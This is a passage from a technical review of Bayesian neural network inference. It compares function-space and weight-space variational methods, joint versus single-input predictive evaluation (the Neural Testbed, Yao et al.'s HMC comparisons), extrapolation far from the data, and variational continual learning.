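On four of the five, both function-space methods scored far higher than the exact posterior they are supposed to approximate. Some of the difference may come from how each method sets its prior and noise level, but a method that matched the exact posterior's predictions could not score that much higher.

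The more direct evidence is limited. Cinquin and Bamler measured how far samples from each approximation were from samples from an exact Gaussian process posterior on the same five datasets, and found their method closer than that of Sun and colleagues. They did not include weight-space VI, and the comparison would have been unfair because it has a different prior and so a different exact posterior. A fair test would give weight-space and function-space VI the same network and prior and compare both with HMC. Rudner and colleagues' method would allow this test, but they don't report one. Function-space methods can follow a chosen function prior on small problems, but nobody has shown that they approximate the exact posterior of a large network better than weight-space VI does.

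These methods also need more computation. In Cinquin and Bamler's method, evaluating the linearised network takes about three times the work of an ordinary forward pass, and there is also a matrix calculation that grows as M³, where M is the number of measurement points. They used 500 points for tables of data with up to 49 inputs, but only 20 to 25 for images with 784 pixels. The matrix calculation of Wild and colleagues grows in the same way, typically with 100 points. These calculations are small next to that of an exact Gaussian process, which grows as N³ for N training points, but a few dozen images per step can cover only a tiny part of the space of possible images.

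### Should the prior come from the architecture?

Wilson and Izmailov dispute the premise that weight priors are uninformative, arguing that a vague Gaussian prior over the weights becomes a structured prior over functions when combined with a suitable architecture. A convolutional network, for example, treats an object in much the same way wherever it appears in an image. They found that a convolutional network with random weights gave more similar outputs for two images of the same digit than for images of different digits.

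On the largest regression dataset that Sun and colleagues tested, which concerns the speed of GPU programs, a sparse Gaussian process had a root-mean-square error of 21.3, compared with 5.1 for Bayes by Backprop and 4.8 for function-space VI. Using a network reduced the error far more than moving the prior from weights to functions. Some architectures also work poorly with certain function priors. Cinquin and Bamler found that small ReLU networks underfitted when the prior favoured smooth functions and lost their uncertainty when it favoured rough ones, whereas small tanh networks worked with most standard priors.

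The case for function priors is strongest when data is scarce and the modeler knows something specific that the architecture does not encode, such as a period or a law of physics. The ocean experiment met both conditions. The HMC results on corrupted images also count against relying on the architecture alone, since the standard weight prior there left out something people know about images.

For photographs, however, nobody can write down a Gaussian process that describes a good classifier. The function prior of Rudner and colleagues mostly encodes the assumption that the network should be uncertain about images like the context images. That assumption is useful, but how useful depends on how well the context images represent the unfamiliar inputs the network will be given.

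## Tasks that need more than calibrated single predictions

Accuracy, NLL, ECE and agreement with HMC all evaluate a model's predictions one input at a time. That is enough for a program that labels photographs one by one, but an approximation can score well on single predictions and still fail when a learner must choose what to try next or discard old data. Choosing what to try next also requires information about how predictions at different inputs depend on one another. Discarding old data requires a weight distribution that still works when new data arrive.

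### Two coins

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the first problem with two models of a coin. In one, the coin is fair. In the other, it always lands the same way, and is equally likely to be always heads or always tails. Both models give a 50 per cent chance of heads on the next toss, so no score for single tosses can distinguish them. But for ten heads in a row, the first gives a probability of 0.5¹⁰, about 0.1 per cent, and the second gives 50 per cent.

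The first model's uncertainty is aleatoric, and no number of tosses will move its prediction from 50 per cent. The second model's uncertainty is epistemic, and a single toss removes all of it. In a BNN, each sampled network gives its own probability p of heads. The averaged prediction is the mean of p, while the prediction for two tosses also depends on how much the networks disagree:

P(two heads) = (mean of p)² + variance of p

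A fair coin and a coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails both land heads with probability 0.5 on a single toss. The probability of two heads in two tosses is 0.5 squared plus the variance of the coin's probability of heads. That variance is 0 for the fair coin and 0.25 for the other, so the probabilities of two heads are 0.25 and 0.5. For two different inputs, the covariance between their probabilities takes the place of the variance. Temperature scaling can correct a single network's confidence, but the network will still treat outcomes as independent.

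The difference matters when someone has to act. Suppose a player has 100 tosses, wants as many heads as possible, and can choose before each toss between a fair coin and one that always lands on the same, unknown side. Using only the fair coin yields 50 heads on average. Trying the other coin first, and keeping it only if it lands heads, yields about 75.

Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, give an example without repeated trials. A service recommends two films to a user who belongs to one of two equally likely types. Film 1 appeals only to one type and film 2 only to the other, so each has a 50 per cent chance of pleasing the user. Films 3 and 4 each have a 62 per cent chance. Recommending the two films with the highest individual chances, 3 and 4, leaves a 13 per cent risk that the user likes neither. If the service recommends films 1 and 2 instead, the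 user is almost certain to like one of them.

Wen and colleagues also prove that choosing by approximate joint predictions lowers expected reward by at most √(2D), if the reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends on a set of future outcomes. Here D is the average KL divergence from the exact joint predictions to the approximate ones. If D is 0.02 nats, the loss is at most 0.2. This KL divergence has its arguments in the opposite order from the one in VI, so it heavily penalises an approximation that rules out outcomes the exact posterior allows. Under some technical conditions, D approaches the function error, measured in this order, as the number of outcomes grows.

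### Better scores from worse posteriors

In *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019) tested whether good scores on single predictions indicate an accurate posterior. They compared ten methods with long HMC runs on problems small enough to plot. For regression, they fitted networks with one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units to data from two curves. The first was 0.1x³, with no training data between −1 and 1. The second was a sine-like curve with only two training points in its middle third. The prior allowed much more variation than the first curve needed, but suited the second.

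Probabilistic backpropagation (PBP) in the table fits independent Gaussians without maximising the ELBO. Width is the average width of the 95 per cent intervals, and coverage is the share of test values inside them.

| Method | Log-likelihood, cubic | Width, cubic | Log-likelihood, sine-like | Coverage, sine-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | −0.42 | 3.09 | −1.40 | 86% |
| SGHMC | −0.53 | 3.71 | −1.27 | 86% |
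| Deep ensemble | −0.27 | 2.12 | −6.65 | 84% |
| Bayes by Backprop | −0.45 | 3.24 | −41.12 | 46% |
| PBP | −0.25 | 2.01 | −106.78 | 32% |

PBP had the best log-likelihood on the cubic curve and the worst on the other. Its intervals on the cubic were 2.01 wide, and noise alone would make them 1.96 wide, so PBP's predictions included almost no uncertainty about the curve, even where it had no data. The curve happened to pass where PBP predicted, so HMC scored lower for giving more probability to other curves. The test values also appear to contain no noise, since even the true curve would have an average log-likelihood of about −0.73 on noisy values. Noise-free test values further favour narrow intervals.

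Yao and colleagues conclude that such scores conflate how well the model suits the data with how accurate the inference is. The scores were a better but still imperfect guide to inference accuracy on the second curve, where the model suited the data. SGHMC scored slightly above HMC on that curve, although the difference is within the error bars.

Bayes by Backprop is a less clear case. Yao and colleagues describe its variance on the cubic curve as too low, but its intervals were wider than HMC's on average. Both findings can be true if the method was too uncertain near the data and too confident in the gap, as in the regression experiments of Foong and colleagues.

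Starting Bayes by Backprop and two other methods from the mean of the HMC samples made little difference, and methods designed to capture correlations between weights were no closer to HMC. For the cubic curve, Yao and colleagues also fitted a Gaussian with all correlations between weights directly to the HMC samples. Each weight's samples looked roughly normally distributed, but the Gaussian's predictions had a very different mean and variance from HMC's.

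### The Neural Testbed

Osband and colleagues avoid the first of these two questions by generating data from a known distribution over networks. Each problem in the Neural Testbed starts with a random ReLU network with two hidden layers of 50 units, which assigns class probabilities to points in a plane. The testbed draws between 1 and 1,000 labelled points from that network, at three levels of label noise, and trains each method on them. It measures the KL divergence from the true label probabilities to the method's predictions, both for one test input at a time and for ten inputs together. Even the exact posterior has a positive loss, because the data do not fully determine which network generated them.

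| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Loss, one input | Loss, ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.3% | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 79.3% | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 79.3% | 0.081 | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 79.0% | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
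| Stochastic-gradient sampler | 79.6% | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods score almost the same in the first three columns but fall into two groups in the last. A single network treats the ten labels as independent, so its joint loss is about ten times its loss on one input, as expected. Bayes by Backprop, dropout and the plain ensemble do no better, so the disagreement between their sampled networks carries almost no useful information. The sampler's joint loss is well below ten times its loss on one input, because its networks disagree in ways that make one label useful for predicting the next.

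The two methods that did well with less computation both build in variety among networks. A hypermodel generates a network's weights from a random input. A prior function is a fixed random network whose output is added to that of one ensemble member, so members continue to differ where data are scarce. Prior functions helped most with small training sets.

Osband and colleagues then applied the same methods to choosing among 1,000 actions with 50 features each. They used Thompson sampling, in which the learner draws one function from its approximate posterior and takes the action that looks best under that function. The total reward lost over 50,000 steps correlated strongly with the joint loss but not significantly with the loss on single inputs. They left the stochastic-gradient sampler out of this test because it needed far too much computation.

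The testbed is a narrow test, although its data don't happen to favour any method. The trained networks have the same architecture as the ones that generate the labels, and the researchers tuned every method partly on the joint loss. Changing the activation function or width of the generating network largely preserved the ranking of methods on joint predictions but sometimes reversed rankings on single predictions. *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) reports that two versions of linearised Laplace, which Foong and colleagues recommended for gaps between clusters, had similar accuracy to a single network on the testbed but significantly worse KL losses.

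### Choosing the test inputs

Wang and colleagues wrote in a 2021 paper on regression, quoted by Wen and colleagues, that joint likelihoods in practice "provide little new information beyond marginal likelihoods". *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up to the testbed, suggests when this would happen, using the example of a bag of a million coins with unknown biases. Ten random draws almost never include the same coin twice, so a model that treats every toss as fair does as well as the exact posterior, although it would never learn which coins to prefer. Random test inputs in many dimensions are like those draws, since few of them are close enough for one label to help much in predicting another.

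Testing one coin ten times would expose that model, but it would miss a model that learns from tosses and ignores which coin produced them. Osband and colleagues therefore draw two inputs at random and take all ten test cases from those two. In logistic regression with five or more input dimensions, this paired test separated the best possible predictor from a constant 50 per cent prediction by at least a factor of two with only ten test cases, while a test with 10,000 independent inputs did not. On real datasets, tuned methods again scored alike on single predictions and differed on joint ones, and testbed results predicted which methods would do well.

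*Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) continues this line of research by adding a small network, the epinet, to an ordinary one. It reports better joint predictions than the benchmark methods, with less computation. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) again finds that joint prediction scores track performance in decision problems.

### Far from the data

A method that is well calibrated near the training data also may not be calibrated far from it. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) tests six classification methods on two synthetic datasets whose true class probabilities are known at every point. Four use neural networks, including an ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout. The other two are a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture, which models the density of the inputs as well as the labels. All six were reasonably calibrated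 where training data were plentiful.

Most of the training points lay within about 30 units of the centre. At distances of 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000 units, most of the ReLU networks gave one class a probability near 1, with almost no spread between sampled networks. Training on 10,000 points instead of 250 made no difference. The Gaussian process gave probabilities of about 0.5 and high uncertainty at the same distances.

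A ReLU network becomes linear far enough out in any direction, so its raw output keeps growing with distance. A slope of just 0.02 gives an output of 20 at a distance of 1,000, where the probability differs from 1 by about two parts in a billion. A distribution over weights can prevent this near-certainty only if some sampled networks slope upwards and others downwards, because the averaged probability far away is roughly the share that slope upwards. Grefsrud and colleagues did not test mean-field VI, but the argument applies to it too. If its sampled slopes vary too little, nearly all of them will have the same sign.

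Grefsrud and colleagues also trained on two classes with identical distributions, so the correct prediction is 50 per cent everywhere. Far from the data, the ensemble's and dropout's predictions varied greatly with direction and training settings. Networks with tanh units were only sometimes more uncertain there. On one of the main datasets, the networks' extreme predictions in the outer part of the test set matched the true class frequencies almost perfectly, so the networks would look very well calibrated to anyone who didn't know how they extrapolate.

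### Carrying the weights forward

In all of these tests, a user trains a model and then queries it. In continual learning, a model learns a sequence of tasks and loses access to each dataset before the next arrives. Ordinary training tends to overwrite what the network learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Bayes' rule could in principle prevent this, because the posterior after one task is the correct prior for the next.

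Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Variational Continual Learning*, put a mean-field Gaussian in place of the exact posterior at every step. For task t they maximise

E_q [ log p(D_t | w) ] − KL( q ‖ q_{t−1} )

where q_{t−1} is the approximation left by the previous task. This is the ordinary ELBO with a new prior. *A Unifying Bayesian View of Continual Learning* (2019) calls methods of this type prior-focused, and *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025) still uses variational continual learning (VCL) as its main example of the variational approach.

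Here the weight distribution matters in its own right. Wen and colleagues study a learner that updates its parameters after each example, discards the example and is scored only on its next single prediction. They prove that if the learner's total remaining loss is within ε nats of the exact posterior's, its parameters must retain all but ε nats of the information that past data hold about the joint distribution of future labels. The learner therefore needs good joint information now to make good single predictions later.

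A model with two weights shows what a mean-field approximation loses. Both weights have a standard normal prior. Task 1 measures w₁ + w₂ and task 2 measures w₁ alone. Both measurements equal 1 and have a noise variance of 1/99. After task 1, the exact posterior and its mean-field approximation have the same mean, about 0.5 for each weight. Their standard deviations for the sum differ slightly, at 0.10 for the exact posterior and 0.14 for the approximation. The larger difference is that the approximation leaves out the negative correlation between the weights.

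| Mean after both tasks | w₁ | w₂ | w₁ + w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.990 | 0.010 | 1.000 |
| Mean-field VI on both tasks at once | 0.990 | 0.010 | 1.000 |
| Mean-field VI, one task after the other | 0.747 | 0.497 | 1.245 |

The sequential learner gets task 2 wrong because the first approximation gave w₁ too little variance. It also forgets task 1 because nothing in the second update moves w₂. The second update is exact, so all the error comes from the first approximation, even though that approximation predicted task 1 well.

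A small KL divergence means that the approximation is accurate where it puts its own probability, but the next task uses it at whatever weights the new data favor. *Continual Learning from the Perspective of Compression* (2020) argues that the resulting error could be arbitrarily large, and that one way to bound it would be to keep the approximate density close to the exact one at every weight setting. *Temporal-Difference Variational Continual Learning* (2024) adds that the errors compound, since each step relies on only the latest approximation.

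### What the experiments found

Nguyen and colleagues raised the worry about accumulated error themselves, but their results were good. In one test, each of ten tasks scrambled the pixels of handwritten digits in a different fixed way. After the last task, VCL averaged 90 per cent accuracy over all ten, compared with 82 to 86 per cent for three rival methods, including elastic weight consolidation. The rivals' penalty strength had been tuned, a setting VCL doesn't have. Keeping 200 examples from each task for a final round of training raised VCL's accuracy to 93 per cent, and keeping 5,000 raised it to 95.5 per cent, so the weight distribution had lost information about earlier tasks that old data could restore.

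A second test split the digits into five pairs, such as 0 against 1, and VCL reached 97.0 per cent accuracy. However, the network had a separate output layer for each pair and was told at test time which pair to use. Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023), in *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, repeated the test with one shared output layer, as the Bayesian recursion assumes. VCL was then barely better than ordinary training at retaining old tasks. Much of its success on this benchmark therefore came from the separate output layers.

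Kessler and colleagues first suspected that the mean-field Gaussian caused forgetting, so they replaced it. On five simple two-dimensional tasks, they sampled the posterior of a small network with HMC, fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the samples and used the mixture as the prior for the next task. The network still forgot earlier tasks and did not do much better than VCL with a shared output layer. When they sampled the same network's posterior on all five tasks at once, it classified every test point correctly, so a good posterior existed. They attribute the forgetting to the mixture, which reproduced predictions on the current task but dropped regions of weight space that the next task needed.

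This result supports the defenders of mean-field methods in one respect, since a much richer approximation failed too. It also confirms that a distribution that will serve as a prior must do more than match the current predictions. Researchers who work on VCL have mostly responded by keeping the mean-field family and changing other parts of the method. Nguyen and colleagues keep a few old examples, and *Temporal-Difference Variational Continual Learning* uses several earlier approximations so that an error in one has less influence. *Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning* (2019) looks for improvements that keep the Gaussian with independent weights.

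Even exact inference can forget earlier tasks if the model is wrong. Kessler and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates a single mean from data centred on −1 in the first task and +1 in the second. After equal amounts of data from each task, exact updating gives an estimate near 0, which is wrong for both. With 200 observations from the first task and 20 from the second, the estimate is near −0.82. Kessler and colleagues therefore recommend modelling how the tasks arise instead of relying on a posterior over weights. They report that a simple method of this kind, which represents each class by a prototype, competes with the best Bayesian methods on image benchmarks where new classes keep arriving.
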